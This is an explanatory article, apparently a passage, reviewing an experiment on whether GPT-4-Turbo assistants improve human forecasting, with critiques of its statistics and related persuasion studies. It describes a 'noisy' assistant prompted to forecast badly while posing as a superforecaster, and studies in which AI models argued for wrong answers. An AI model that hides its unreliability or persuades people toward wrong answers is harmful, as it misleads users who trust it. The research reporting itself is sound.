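# Do LLM assistants improve human forecasting? The Schoenegger et al. experiment

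## The question and the design of the experiment

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, makes people better at predicting events and quantities. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities with access to a chatbot. Some had GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models available, while a comparison group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast. The people with GPT-4-Turbo made smaller errors, by roughly a quarter on average, even when the researchers had set the assistant up to forecast badly. Everyone had a chatbot, so the experiment did not measure how forecasting with an assistant compares with forecasting without one.

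Philipp Schoenegger worked at the London School of Economics, Peter Park at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ezra Karger at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Sean Trott at the University of California San Diego. The fifth author, Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, is a psychologist whose forecasting tournaments produced much of the field's vocabulary.

### Judgmental forecasting

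Judgmental forecasting means predicting events or quantities by human judgement. Forecasters may consult data and statistical models, but they decide the final prediction themselves. In time-series forecasting, by contrast, a statistical procedure extrapolates from past values.

Superforecasters are people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments, where many people give numerical forecasts on the same questions and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner described superforecasters' habits in the book *Superforecasting* and summarised their advice in ten "commandments", which Schoenegger et al. later gave to a chatbot.

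Much of that advice concerns base rates, or how often something has happened in similar past cases. To predict whether the Speaker of the US House of Representatives will lose the post within five weeks, a forecaster could start with how often Speakers have lost it in past five-week periods, and only then consider the current Speaker's troubles. People who skip the first step commit what psychologists call base-rate neglect.

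The crowd median is the middle forecast of a group, used as the group's joint forecast. If five people guess 10, 20, 30, 40 and 900, the median is 30, while the mean is 200. Crowd medians tend to be more accurate than most individual forecasts in the group, because people err in different directions and their errors partly cancel. The errors cancel less when everybody relies on the same source, as could easily happen with a chatbot.

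Schoenegger and colleagues chose forecasting partly because a high score on a standard test may mean only that the answers were in the text the LLM was trained on. The answers to the forecasting questions did not exist yet when participants submitted their forecasts, so the model could not have learned them. The researchers also had a practical motive, since law, business and policy all depend on forecasts, and an hour with a chatbot costs far less than an hour with a human assistant.

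Earlier results were only partly encouraging. Schoenegger and Park had entered GPT-4 by itself in a real forecasting tournament in 2023, where it did significantly worse than the human crowd median and not significantly better than assigning 50% to every question. Other researchers had paired people with statistical models in a system called SAGE, built for a competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, and the pairing outperformed people working without the models. Unlike SAGE's users, a participant with an LLM could converse with it, asking for a forecast, missing background, or criticism of a draft estimate.

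### Participants, pay and questions

The researchers recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They had calculated beforehand that they needed 1,148 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between groups, which psychologists conventionally call small.

Schoenegger and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the superforecasting assistant, the noisy assistant or the control assistant in a ratio of 1.5:1:1. Participants had to open the chatbot and send it at least one message, and could then use it as much as they liked, up to a limit of 25 messages. The researchers set this limit to discourage people from using GPT-4-Turbo for their own purposes, and did not tell participants about it.

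The researchers then excluded 161 people who had failed an attention check, never opened the link, or opened it and written nothing. That left 991 people, with an average age of about 43 and a nearly even split between women and men. The researchers had publicly preregistered these exclusions before seeing the data, but the paper doesn't break down the 161 by group. If people were more likely to give up on the weaker chatbot, the remaining groups were no longer quite the ones created by random assignment.

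Everyone earned \$5, and three participants drawn at random from the ten most accurate won another \$100 each. When only the best forecaster wins a prize, a risky guess can pay better than an honest estimate. Drawing the winners from a larger group reduces the incentive to guess this way.

Data collection took place on 21 November 2023, more than five weeks before the answers were due. The participants forecast:

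1. the closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average, an index of US transport shares, on 29 December 2023;
2. the number of refugees and migrants arriving in Europe by sea across the Mediterranean during December;
3. Bitcoin's network hash rate on 31 December, meaning the number of computations per second that the network's machines perform, in trillions;
4. the number of commercial flights operating worldwide on 31 December;
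5. the number of AI papers appearing during December on arXiv, the server where researchers post work before journal publication;
6. the closing value of the US dollar in Russian rubles on 30 December.

Participants could enter any number. This matters most for the hash rate, because it is unfamiliar to most people and someone who misreads the unit or the question can be off by a factor of thousands or more.

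### The three assistants

All three chatbots were on websites made to look like ChatGPT, with a welcome message. The superforecasting and noisy assistants used the same version of GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released on 6 November 2023 and trained on data up to April of that year. Neither had internet access or any information beyond its training data and instructions, so on the day of the experiment their knowledge of exchange rates and share prices was about seven months old. Schoenegger and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 0.8 to match ordinary public chatbots.

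The two assistants differed in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before the user writes anything. The superforecasting assistant's prompt described an experienced superforecaster who starts from the base rate for similar past events and adjusts for whatever is special about the present case. The assistant was to set out the evidence on both sides, explain how it weighed it, and finish with a best estimate and a range that would probably contain the outcome. The prompt also listed the headings of the ten commandments, which include triage, breaking hard problems into tractable parts, and balancing the "inside view" (the details of this case) against the "outside view" (the record of similar ones). Schoenegger and colleagues describe the superforecasting assistant as their best attempt at a helpful assistant, aimed more at well-reasoned conversation than at getting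 the most accurate number from the model.

The word "noisy" understates the other prompt, which described a forecaster with "a track record of terrible predictions" who ignores base rates and comparison cases, adopts an extreme personal view, admits no uncertainty and picks a number far from any historical trend. The prompt also instructed the model to conceal all this and present itself as a superforecaster. Every forecast had to include an argument and a number. As a check, the researchers asked both assistants the six questions without a participant involved, and the superforecasting assistant was more accurate on all six.

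The control assistant ran on DaVinci-003, a much smaller and weaker OpenAI model. Its two-sentence prompt said it was a helpful assistant and added, "You do not provide forecasts at all". The researchers gave the control group a chatbot, rather than none, so that everyone would follow the same procedure. People sent to another website to discuss the questions may think harder about them than people who aren't, and that extra effort could be mistaken for a benefit of the AI. The researchers also judged DaVinci-003 to be roughly as capable as the free chatbots anyone could already use. They list as a limitation that a difference between the groups could come from GPT-4-Turbo helping its users or from the weaker chatbot hindering the control group.

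### How the researchers scored the forecasts

The raw error on a question is the distance between forecast and outcome, in either direction. An error of 500 refugees and an error of 500 rubles have nothing in common, however, so Schoenegger and colleagues divided each error by the control group's standard deviation on that question, a measure of how widely the control group's errors were spread. For question $i$, with forecast $F_i$, outcome $A_i$ and control-group standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the standardised error is

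$$s_i = \frac{|F_i - A_i|}{\sigma_i}$$

Suppose a participant predicts that the dollar will close at 99 rubles, and it closes at 90. The error is 9 rubles. If the control group's standard deviation is 12 rubles, the standardised error is 9/12, or 0.75. A forecast of 81 would get the same score. A participant's overall score is the average over the six questions, and lower is better. To make sure participants understood the raw measure, the researchers explained it with an example and required them to pass a one-question quiz before continuing.

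If a third participant types 9,900 by mistake, the standardised error is more than 800, enough to outweigh hundreds of careful forecasts. Winsorising guards against this by pulling extreme values in to a set bound. The researchers did this twice. Before dividing by the standard deviation, they winsorised the errors at the 5% level at both ends. With 200 errors on a question, the ten largest would shrink to the size of the next largest, and the ten smallest would rise to the size of the next smallest. After dividing, they pulled in any values still beyond three standard deviations.

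The 5% step appears to have been winsorising, although the paper describes it as "removing" the extreme values, which would be trimming. One of the later analyses uses 5,946 scores, exactly six for each of the 991 participants, so no scores had been removed.

Schoenegger and colleagues also departed from their preregistered plan at this step. They had planned to apply the 5% limit only to the control group, but they applied it to all three groups because a few outliers dominated the averages under the original rule, with groups differing by up to a factor of a thousand on some questions. The change was reasonable, since limiting extreme answers in only one group would have made for an odd comparison. But the researchers made it after seeing the data, and it reduced the worst errors of the groups whose improvement they were measuring.

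### The four hypotheses

The researchers framed each hypothesis as a "null", a statement of no difference that the data might then overturn.

Null hypothesis 1 was that forecasting accuracy does not differ between people with either GPT-4-Turbo assistant and people with the control assistant. Schoenegger et al. expected to reject it. They predicted that people with the superforecasting assistant would forecast most accurately, followed by those with the noisy assistant and then those with the control.

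Null hypothesis 2 is that the assistants help high-skilled and low-skilled forecasters equally. Studies of consultants, customer-support agents and programmers had found that weaker performers gain most from an LLM, and Schoenegger and colleagues predicted the same here. To measure skill, they asked three probability questions before the main task: whether US petrol would exceed \$4 a gallon by the end of the year, whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would strike anywhere in the world, and whether Mike Johnson would cease to be Speaker of the House. They scored the answers with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Saying 80% for something that then happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. Participants also guessed the average answer that others would give. The researchers ranked them on both tasks, combined the rankings and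 called the top half higher-skilled. Three questions are a thin test of skill, and the earthquake question mainly picks out people who know that earthquakes of that size happen somewhere on most days. The researchers say that the measure supports only broad comparisons.

Null hypothesis 3 was that the accuracy of the crowd median would not differ between the groups. Here Schoenegger et al. predicted that the chatbot would reduce accuracy, because they reasoned that steering many people towards the same number removes the independence that makes crowds accurate.

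Null hypothesis 4 was that the assistants help as much on hard questions as on easy ones, and Schoenegger et al. made no prediction either way. People might defer to the chatbot when a question baffles them, or not consult it when a question looks simple. A random tenth of the control group, about thirty people, rated the difficulty of the six questions and found the refugee and hash-rate questions hardest. Testing several hypotheses raises the chance of a false positive, so the plan included a statistical correction.

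### Publication history

Schoenegger and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 12 February 2024 and revised it on 22 August. In the February version, which did not yet list Trott as an author, they called the noisy assistant "biased" and reported a headline improvement of 23% for both assistants. In the revision, the improvement was between 24% and 28%. They also ran an exploratory analysis without the hash-rate question, which they chose to leave out after seeing the data. Those figures changed from 43% and 28% in the February version to 41% and 29% in the revision.

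Most of this looks like a change of scale. Dividing the February scores on each question by the control group's February standard deviation gives the August scores, to within rounding. Rescaling doesn't as easily explain why the higher-skilled participants were significantly more accurate than the rest in February, while in August the gap was smaller and no longer significant.

The August revision changed the paper's wording more than its numbers. The February version described the 5% winsorising step as "preregistered" without qualification, and the revision added a footnote disclosing the departure from the plan. The February discussion also claimed that people with an LLM forecast significantly better than they would have by themselves, but the experiment could not establish this because every group had a chatbot. The revision removed that sentence, added a section on limitations, and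 ended the abstract with a warning about outliers.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues published *AI-augmented predictions* (2025) in the peer-reviewed journal *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems*. The paper's abstract keeps the figures and the caution from the August version, with only small corrections to grammar and spelling.

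## What the experiment found

### The main result

The mean standardised error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 among people with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 among people with the noisy assistant. Both GPT-4-Turbo groups therefore forecast more accurately than the control group, and Schoenegger and colleagues rejected their first null hypothesis.

The headline percentages come from these means. The superforecasting group's error was 0.21 lower than the control group's 0.89, a reduction of about 24%. The noisy group's error was 0.25 lower, a reduction of 28%. Both percentages are reductions in average error across six very different questions, so the typical forecast was not necessarily a quarter closer to the outcome on each one.

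The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. An analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than random assignment would usually produce, gave a p-value below .001. The researchers then compared the groups in pairs. The superforecasting group's advantage over the control group had a 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.14 to 0.28, and the noisy group's advantage had one of 0.17 to 0.32. Even the low ends of these intervals would be improvements of about 16% and 19%.

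The assistants' advantage was between half and two thirds of a standard deviation of individual participants' scores, well above the 0.2 that the researchers had planned their sample to detect. The groups still overlapped a great deal, and which chatbot someone had would account for only about 7% of the variation in scores. These estimates use a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 within each group, derived from the paper's analysis of variance. The paper prints standard deviations of 0.52, 0.66 and 0.44 beside the three means, but these match the spread of the six question averages within each group, not the spread of participants.

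Schoenegger and colleagues had expected the superforecasting group to do best. Instead, the noisy group's error was 0.04 lower than the superforecasting group's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .391). The confidence interval ran from a 0.03 advantage for the superforecasting group to a 0.11 advantage for the noisy group.

A non-significant difference does not show that two groups are equal. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a p-value is calculated by assuming there is no difference, so it can't also measure how likely that assumption is to be true. Among other remedies, Halsey suggests deciding in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then checking whether the confidence interval stays within that limit. Schoenegger and colleagues had named 0.2 standard deviations as the smallest effect that interested them, which is about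 0.08 here. The interval extends past that limit only in the noisy assistant's favour, so the noisy assistant could have been noticeably better on this measure, but a noticeable advantage for the superforecasting assistant would be hard to reconcile with the data.

### Results question by question

That conclusion depends heavily on one of the six questions. The table gives the mean standardised error for each.

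| Question | Control | Superforecasting | Noisy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 2. Mediterranean sea arrivals | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 3. Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| 4. Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 5. AI papers on arXiv | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 6. US dollar in rubles | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| **Average of all six** | **0.89** | **0.68** | **0.64** |
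| **Average without Question 3** | **0.67** | **0.40** | **0.47** |

The superforecasting group beat the control group on every question except the hash rate. Its error was less than half the control group's on sea arrivals, flights and AI papers. The noisy group also beat the control group on five questions, though only barely on sea arrivals. It did worse than the control group on the ruble.

The hash rate stands out in every column. It accounts for more than half of the superforecasting group's total error (2.10 out of 4.09). Dividing by the control group's standard deviation gives every question the same spread in that group, but not the same average error. The control group's average error was 0.39 standard deviations on flights and about five times that on the hash rate. A group could therefore make up for larger errors on other questions by doing somewhat less badly on the hash rate,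 as the noisy group did. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many participants misunderstood the question.

In an exploratory analysis that excluded Question 3, the mean error was 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 for the superforecasting group and 0.47 for the noisy group. The reported improvements of 41% and 29% come from this analysis, although the rounded means give 40% for the first. The superforecasting group's error was 0.08 lower than the noisy group's (p = .024, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.15). This is modest evidence for a comparison the researchers chose after seeing the data, and they call for replication before concluding that the superforecasting prompt helps more.

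The advantage of both GPT-4-Turbo groups over the control group is more robust and does not depend on any single question. Leaving out each question in turn and recalculating the averages from the table gives an improvement of 18% to 40% for the superforecasting group and 23% to 34% for the noisy group. But the superforecasting group comes out ahead of the noisy group only if Question 3 is removed. Removing Question 1 produces a tie, and removing any other question leaves the noisy group ahead.

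Question 3, on the hash rate, does not account for all of the noisy group's success. This group also did better than the superforecasting group on the Dow Jones Transportation Average (0.41 against 0.66) and on flights (0.03 against 0.15). Each GPT-4-Turbo group therefore did better on three of the six questions.

An error of 0.03 on the flight question means that the noisy group's forecasts were off by 3% of the control group's standard deviation, not 3% of the true number. A few wild guesses in the control group could make that standard deviation very large. The paper doesn't give the standard deviations in flights, rubles or refugees, so readers can't convert the scores back to those units.

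### What the assistants forecast when asked directly

The noisy assistant's own forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasting assistant's on every question, which makes the noisy group's results more surprising. The table shows how far each assistant's forecast was above or below the outcome and which group of participants did better.

| Question | Superforecasting assistant | Noisy assistant | More accurate participants |
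|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1. Dow Jones Transportation Average | −6% | +13% | Noisy group |
| 2. Mediterranean sea arrivals | +20% | +471% | Superforecasting group |
| 3. Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | Noisy group |
| 4. Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | Noisy group |
| 5. AI papers on arXiv | −55% | +322% | Superforecasting group |
| 6. US dollar in rubles | −15% | +70% | Superforecasting group |

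The noisy assistant's forecasts were too high on all six questions, and its forecast for sea arrivals was nearly six times the true figure. The superforecasting assistant was not very reliable either. It forecast fewer than half as many AI papers as appeared, and its hash rate forecast was too low by about as much as the noisy assistant's was too high.

If participants had simply copied their assistant's number, the superforecasting group should have had the smallest error on every question. On the flights question, the superforecasting assistant's direct forecast was within 4% of the outcome and the noisy assistant's was off by 46%, yet the noisy group had the smaller error. These direct forecasts are only a rough guide to what participants saw, because the paper reports one number per question from each assistant, and at a temperature of 0.8 the same model would often give a different number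 if asked again, especially in the middle of a conversation.

Schoenegger and colleagues concluded that the quality of the model's predictions could not fully explain the improvement. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on forecasting with LLMs, reports that accuracy improved even with an overconfident assistant, but that the experiment did not isolate why.

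### Did weaker forecasters benefit more?

The researchers had predicted that lower-skilled forecasters would benefit most, but they found no sign of this. Among lower-skilled participants, the superforecasting assistant reduced the error by 0.21 compared with the control assistant. The estimated difference in effect between higher-skilled and lower-skilled participants, called an interaction, was 0.004 for the superforecasting assistant (p = .951) and 0.001 for the noisy assistant (p = .985), so the two groups appeared to benefit almost equally.

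The estimate that lower- and higher-skilled participants benefited almost equally is imprecise. The standard error of each interaction was 0.06, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.12 in either direction. If lower-skilled participants gained 0.21 from the superforecasting assistant, higher-skilled participants might have gained anything from 0.09 to 0.32. The experiment could easily have missed a benefit twice as large for lower-skilled participants as for higher-skilled ones.

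This is a general problem with interactions. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that in a balanced study the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it equally well takes sixteen times as many people. In this experiment, the standard error was about 0.03 for the superforecasting assistant's overall effect and 0.06 for its interaction with skill. Schoenegger and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect differences between the groups, not interactions.

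The measure of skill further weakened the test. Participants classed as higher-skilled on the three preliminary questions had an error only 0.06 lower on the main task, which was not a significant difference (p = .232). If these labels barely separate good forecasters from bad ones, the two halves will tend to show similar benefits even if skill does affect how much people benefit. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a longer, one-hour assessment that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy across a wide variety of events. Schoenegger and colleagues drew their six main questions from an early question set for that test, but they measured skill with only the three preliminary questions.

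The estimated interaction also changed between versions of the paper. In February 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues reported that higher-skilled participants gained 0.09 less than the others from the superforecasting assistant. This difference was in the predicted direction but not significant (p = .103). By August it was close to zero, although the participants were the same.

The August discussion counts the result as evidence against the idea that AI helps weaker performers most, but the confidence interval is too wide to support that. This mistake is common. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that 76% to 85% of psychology articles discussing a non-significant finding treat it as showing no effect.

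### Did the assistants help more on hard questions?

The preregistered test also showed no significant difference in the assistants' effect between easier and harder questions. The researchers compared the two questions that participants had rated hardest, sea arrivals and the hash rate, with the other four. The superforecasting assistant reduced the error by 0.25 on the easier questions and by 0.11 less than that on the harder ones (p = .067). The noisy assistant reduced it by 0.23 on the easier questions and by 0.04 more than that on the harder ones (p = .500). After the planned correction for multiple tests, the first p-value rose to .163, while the experiment's main result remained significant (p = .005).

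Because there were only two hard questions, the hash rate again had a large influence. When the researchers left it out, the superforecasting assistant seemed to help more on hard questions, by 0.127, and the noisy assistant seemed to help less, by 0.204. Only the second difference was significant (p = .004, against .055 for the first), whereas both were significant in the February version.

But without the hash rate question, the only hard question left is the one about sea arrivals. The analysis then compares one question with four others, so it can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of anything else unusual about that question. For example, the noisy assistant's direct forecast of arrivals was nearly six times too high, its worst error.

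### Crowd medians

Schoenegger and colleagues had also predicted that the assistants would make crowd medians less accurate. To test this, they calculated each group's median forecast on each question, averaged the results over the six questions, and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

| Average crowd score | Control | Superforecasting | Noisy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
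| Without Question 3 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

With all six questions included, the noisy group's combined forecasts were the most accurate, and the superforecasting group's were not clearly different from the control group's. Without the hash rate question, the noisy group's combined forecasts were the least accurate by a wide margin. The confidence interval for their error was 0.27 to 0.31, compared with 0.12 to 0.18 for the control group. The superforecasting group's combined forecasts then had the lowest error, but the researchers did not consider their lead over the control group's significant.

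Without Question 3, the average person in the noisy group had a smaller error than the average person in the control group (0.47 against 0.67), but the noisy group's crowd score was almost twice as bad. The noisy assistant may have prevented some very large individual errors while also pulling many people in the same direction, so that their remaining errors no longer cancelled out. Its direct forecasts were all too high, which is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

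The paper also leaves some doubt about which median the researchers calculated. They describe the medians as joint forecasts, but say they took the median of each "dependent variable", which elsewhere in the paper means the error. The two can differ. If five people guess 10, 20, 30, 40 and 900 and the outcome is 30, the crowd median is exactly right, but the median of the five individual errors is 10. A median of individual errors would be little help in judging whether a crowd's errors cancel.

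Schoenegger and colleagues say they are largely agnostic about how assistants affect the accuracy of crowd forecasts, but they reject the worry that assistants consistently reduce it. Later papers have cited the experiment less carefully. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025), a paper on AI's role in planning for the future, credits LLM assistants with improving "human superforecasting accuracy" by 23% without reducing the diversity of forecasts. The 23% figure comes from the February version, the participants were ordinary Prolific users rather than superforecasters, and the crowd test measured accuracy, not diversity.

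## Why the noisy assistant helped, and what the comparison can show

People with the noisy assistant made smaller errors than the control group, even though the assistant's own forecasts were poor. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself helped, because talking with a strong model that gives numerical forecasts makes people deliberate, even if the forecasts are bad. They add that quantified uncertainty may also have helped, but that can hardly explain the noisy group's results, because the noisy assistant was instructed not to acknowledge any uncertainty.

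The paper doesn't test the idea directly. The researchers asked participants afterwards how they had used their assistant, but the paper reports neither the answers nor any analysis of the conversations. Readers can't tell whether people argued with the assistant, reconsidered a first guess, or asked for a number and typed it in.

The results on individual questions suggest that the noisy assistant's forecasts influenced its users. Those forecasts came closest on the share index, the flights and the hash rate, the same three questions on which its users beat the superforecasting group. Three questions picked at random from the six would match one time in twenty, so this is only a hint. But the match would be a strange coincidence if users had ignored the forecasts and merely thought harder.

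### Rescue from wild guesses

A simpler explanation is that almost any number from GPT-4-Turbo would keep some people from being wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Even the noisy assistant's worst direct forecast was less than six times the true figure. Someone with no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day could easily be much further off, and for that person a number 46% too high is a large improvement. The assistant could help in this way without being good at forecasting, as long as its numbers were roughly the right size.

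The spread of the errors fits this explanation. On the flights question, the standard deviation of the scores was 1 in the control group, 0.50 in the superforecasting group and 0.10 in the noisy group. Both assistant groups had a smaller spread than the control group on all six questions, as expected if the assistants mainly prevented extreme answers. The paper's appendix attributes most of the noisy group's advantage over the other two groups to fewer forecasts at the winsorised bound, the maximum error the scoring allowed.

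The clearest case is the hash rate question, where the noisy group's median forecast was about 100,000 times higher and much closer to the truth. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that some participants confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars. People in the noisy group were at most half as likely to enter a number that could have been a price.

Bitcoin traded at about \$37,000 at the time, while the hash rate was around 500 million terahashes per second, so entering the price would make a forecast more than 10,000 times too low. Confusion over units may have added to the problem, although the paper doesn't discuss this. Reports on Bitcoin often give the hash rate in exahashes, which are a million times larger than terahashes, so a person who copied "500" from one would be a million times too low.

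These mistakes all receive nearly the same score because answers of 500 and 37,000 both miss by almost the full 500 million. Comparing the published average crowd scores with and without the hash rate question gives a rough estimate of the median error on that question, about 2.6 in both the control and superforecasting groups but 1.1 in the noisy group. If 2.6 is roughly the score for an answer near zero, at least half the people in the control and superforecasting groups were off by almost the entire hash rate.

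That is a problem for the rescue explanation. The superforecasting assistant's direct forecast was 49% too low, which is still the right order of magnitude. Copying it would have given a standardised error of about 1.3, yet the superforecasting group averaged 2.10. Perhaps the assistant often gave the rate in exahashes, or qualified its estimate so heavily that people relied on their own. The noisy prompt, by contrast, required a number with every forecast and told the model to present it as the best prediction possible. Only the conversations could confirm either guess.

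### Smaller average errors, worse medians

Preventing wild guesses could also explain why the noisy group had smaller individual errors but a worse crowd median once the researchers left out the hash rate question. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't test the mechanism.

Suppose the true value is 100 and five people without useful advice guess 85, 95, 100, 110 and 1,000. Their average error is 186, almost all of it from the last guess, but their median is exactly right. Five others consult an assistant whose estimates are always too high, and they guess 120, 125, 130, 135 and 140. Their average error is only 30 because nobody makes an extreme guess, but their median is 30 too high, and each of them is further off than the first four people in the other group.

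The same pattern appears without the hash rate question. The control group's mean error was more than four times its crowd score, while the noisy group's was less than twice its crowd score. This suggests that a minority of very bad answers pulled up the control group's mean. If the crowd scores are medians of individual errors, as the paper's wording allows, the typical person with the noisy assistant forecast these five questions worse than the typical person in the control group.

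Whether the noisy assistant helped may therefore depend on what the forecasts are for. It might benefit a company that wants to avoid absurd estimates from individual employees, but an organisation that already takes the median of many estimates might do better without it. The size of the benefit also depends on the scoring, because the winsorised bound determines how much an absurd answer counts.

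### What the control group leaves open

The most serious limitation is that nobody forecast without a chatbot. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that LLM assistance might even be worse than no assistance, but consider this unlikely. They are probably right about the most extreme errors, since people can confuse a hash rate with a price on their own. But DaVinci-003 could have hindered the control group by giving people false background information, even while following the instruction not to forecast.

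The researchers also accept that their result combines the effects of advanced reasoning and willingness to discuss numbers, since the control assistant lacked both. Separating these effects would take at least one more group, using GPT-4-Turbo with the control assistant's instruction not to forecast. The deliberation explanation would look much stronger if that group did as well as the treatment groups, but the numbers would be the more likely cause if it did no better than the control group.

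The experiment also cannot establish complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. The researchers say in their discussion that the findings point to the potential for it. But no one in the experiment worked alone, and the researchers report the assistants' direct forecasts as percentage deviations from the truth, not as standardised errors. A rough conversion is possible for the hash rate question, where the superforecasting assistant would have beaten the average person using it. The paper gives too little information to repeat the comparison on the other five questions.

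### Questions, participants and exclusions

The experiment had 991 participants but only six questions. Its confidence intervals mostly reflect variation among people, so they show how much the result might change if different people answered the same questions, but give little indication of how it might change with six different questions.

If we instead treat the questions as the sample, a rough calculation from the average scores gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.40 for the superforecasting group's advantage over the control group, compared with the published 0.14 to 0.28. For the noisy group, the interval is −0.02 to 0.51, compared with 0.17 to 0.32. Six questions are too few for a precise answer, and they aren't a random sample from a larger set. Still, we can be much less certain that the assistants improve forecasting in general than that they improved forecasts of these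 six quantities.

Schoenegger and colleagues chose questions from several fields to make the results more general, but all six asked people to forecast a number about five weeks ahead, with no limit on what they could enter. An assistant could improve accuracy much more by preventing wild guesses on questions like these than on questions that ask for a probability between 0% and 100%.

Another weakness is that the researchers excluded 14% of the people they recruited after random assignment. Preregistering the exclusion rule prevented them from choosing exclusions to suit the results, but it couldn't keep the groups comparable. Analyzing everyone in their original groups would have been a useful check.

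The participants were paid volunteers from the online platform Prolific. The researchers respond to concerns about such samples by citing evidence that people on Prolific provide better data than people on competing platforms. That evidence is more relevant to whether participants were careless than to whether they lacked expertise. A professional who works with refugee statistics or exchange rates already knows the right order of magnitude, so if the assistants mainly prevented wild guesses, they would help that person less.

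Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the hash rate anomaly would recur elsewhere. It isn't clear whether the main result should include that question. One reason to drop it is that a question many people misunderstood is a poor measure of forecasting skill. But noticing such misunderstandings is one of the most useful things an assistant can do, and dropping the question would remove evidence of whether it did.

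### Is bad advice usually harmless?

Experiments on other tasks give little reason to think so. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared good and bad advice with working alone. Schoenegger, Park and Karger were among the authors. In the main experiment, 888 people answered ten two-choice quiz questions and could earn a reward for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a human or the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

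People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. When Claude argued for the right answer, accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points, and when it argued for the wrong one, accuracy fell by 15.1 points. Human persuaders, who had a financial incentive to succeed, raised or lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. In a follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3, good advice raised accuracy by 8.3 points and bad advice lowered it by 17.5 points.

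Liu and colleagues could separate help from harm because one group worked alone. If they had compared only the two kinds of advice, they would have found a gap of about 27 points without knowing how much of it came from Claude's good advice and how much from its bad advice. The evidence from the forecasting experiment is limited in a similar way.

The quiz included some forecasting questions, such as whether the S&P 500 would close higher on a given day. Excluding them raises the loss from Claude's bad advice from 15 points to about 19, so bad advice apparently did less damage to forecasts than to answers about facts. This is partly because nobody knew the outcomes yet. Claude had only a recent trend to go on, so an argument meant to mislead could turn out to be right.

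People's agreement with Claude's wrong answers also fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each further question, while their agreement with its right answers didn't fall significantly. Those who remained at least 80% confident in a correct answer despite Claude's arguments became less willing to follow Claude afterwards. People seem to become more careful after they catch an assistant's error, but they can only catch it if they know enough about the question.

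That is a problem in forecasting, where people can't check advice against the outcome until weeks or months later. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people can't check an AI's advice. In one experiment, 420 students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then consulted an AI about five of them. The AI was either right on all of the first four or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was very confident in (95% on average).

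Students clearly learned from feedback whether to trust the assistant. When they were told the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had given four wrong answers persuaded 21% of them to give up their own correct answer, while one that had given four right answers persuaded 67%. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, and the difference was not significant. In another experiment without feedback, people had little confidence on the final question, and even the consistently wrong assistant persuaded 89% of them.

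Conversation was also more persuasive than a bare answer. Without feedback, a one-line message stating the wrong answer persuaded only 16% to 19% of students. This is relevant to the noisy assistant because it was prompted to argue for its number and hide its bias. Its users had no feedback either, since the outcomes were more than five weeks away.

The noisy assistant may have done so little visible harm partly because people can sometimes tell when a number is wrong. Jones and colleagues discuss an older experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which people estimated the dates of historical events with numerical advice and learned to judge their advisers without feedback. Someone who doesn't know the exact year of the US constitution can still tell that an adviser who dates it to 1450 is unreliable, but would learn much less about an adviser who only chose between two answers.

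The difference in scoring is probably just as important. Someone who accepts a wrong answer in a two-option quiz loses the point, but a wrong number in the forecasting experiment could still be far better than what the person would otherwise have entered. The results are therefore compatible, because bad advice can improve average accuracy when people's own guesses are sometimes absurd and substantially reduce it when they would otherwise have been right.

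### Errors in the AI's confidence

AI advice can also express too much or too little certainty. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which this kind of error helped. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Good calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so about 70% of the cells rated "70% likely" to be blasts are blasts.

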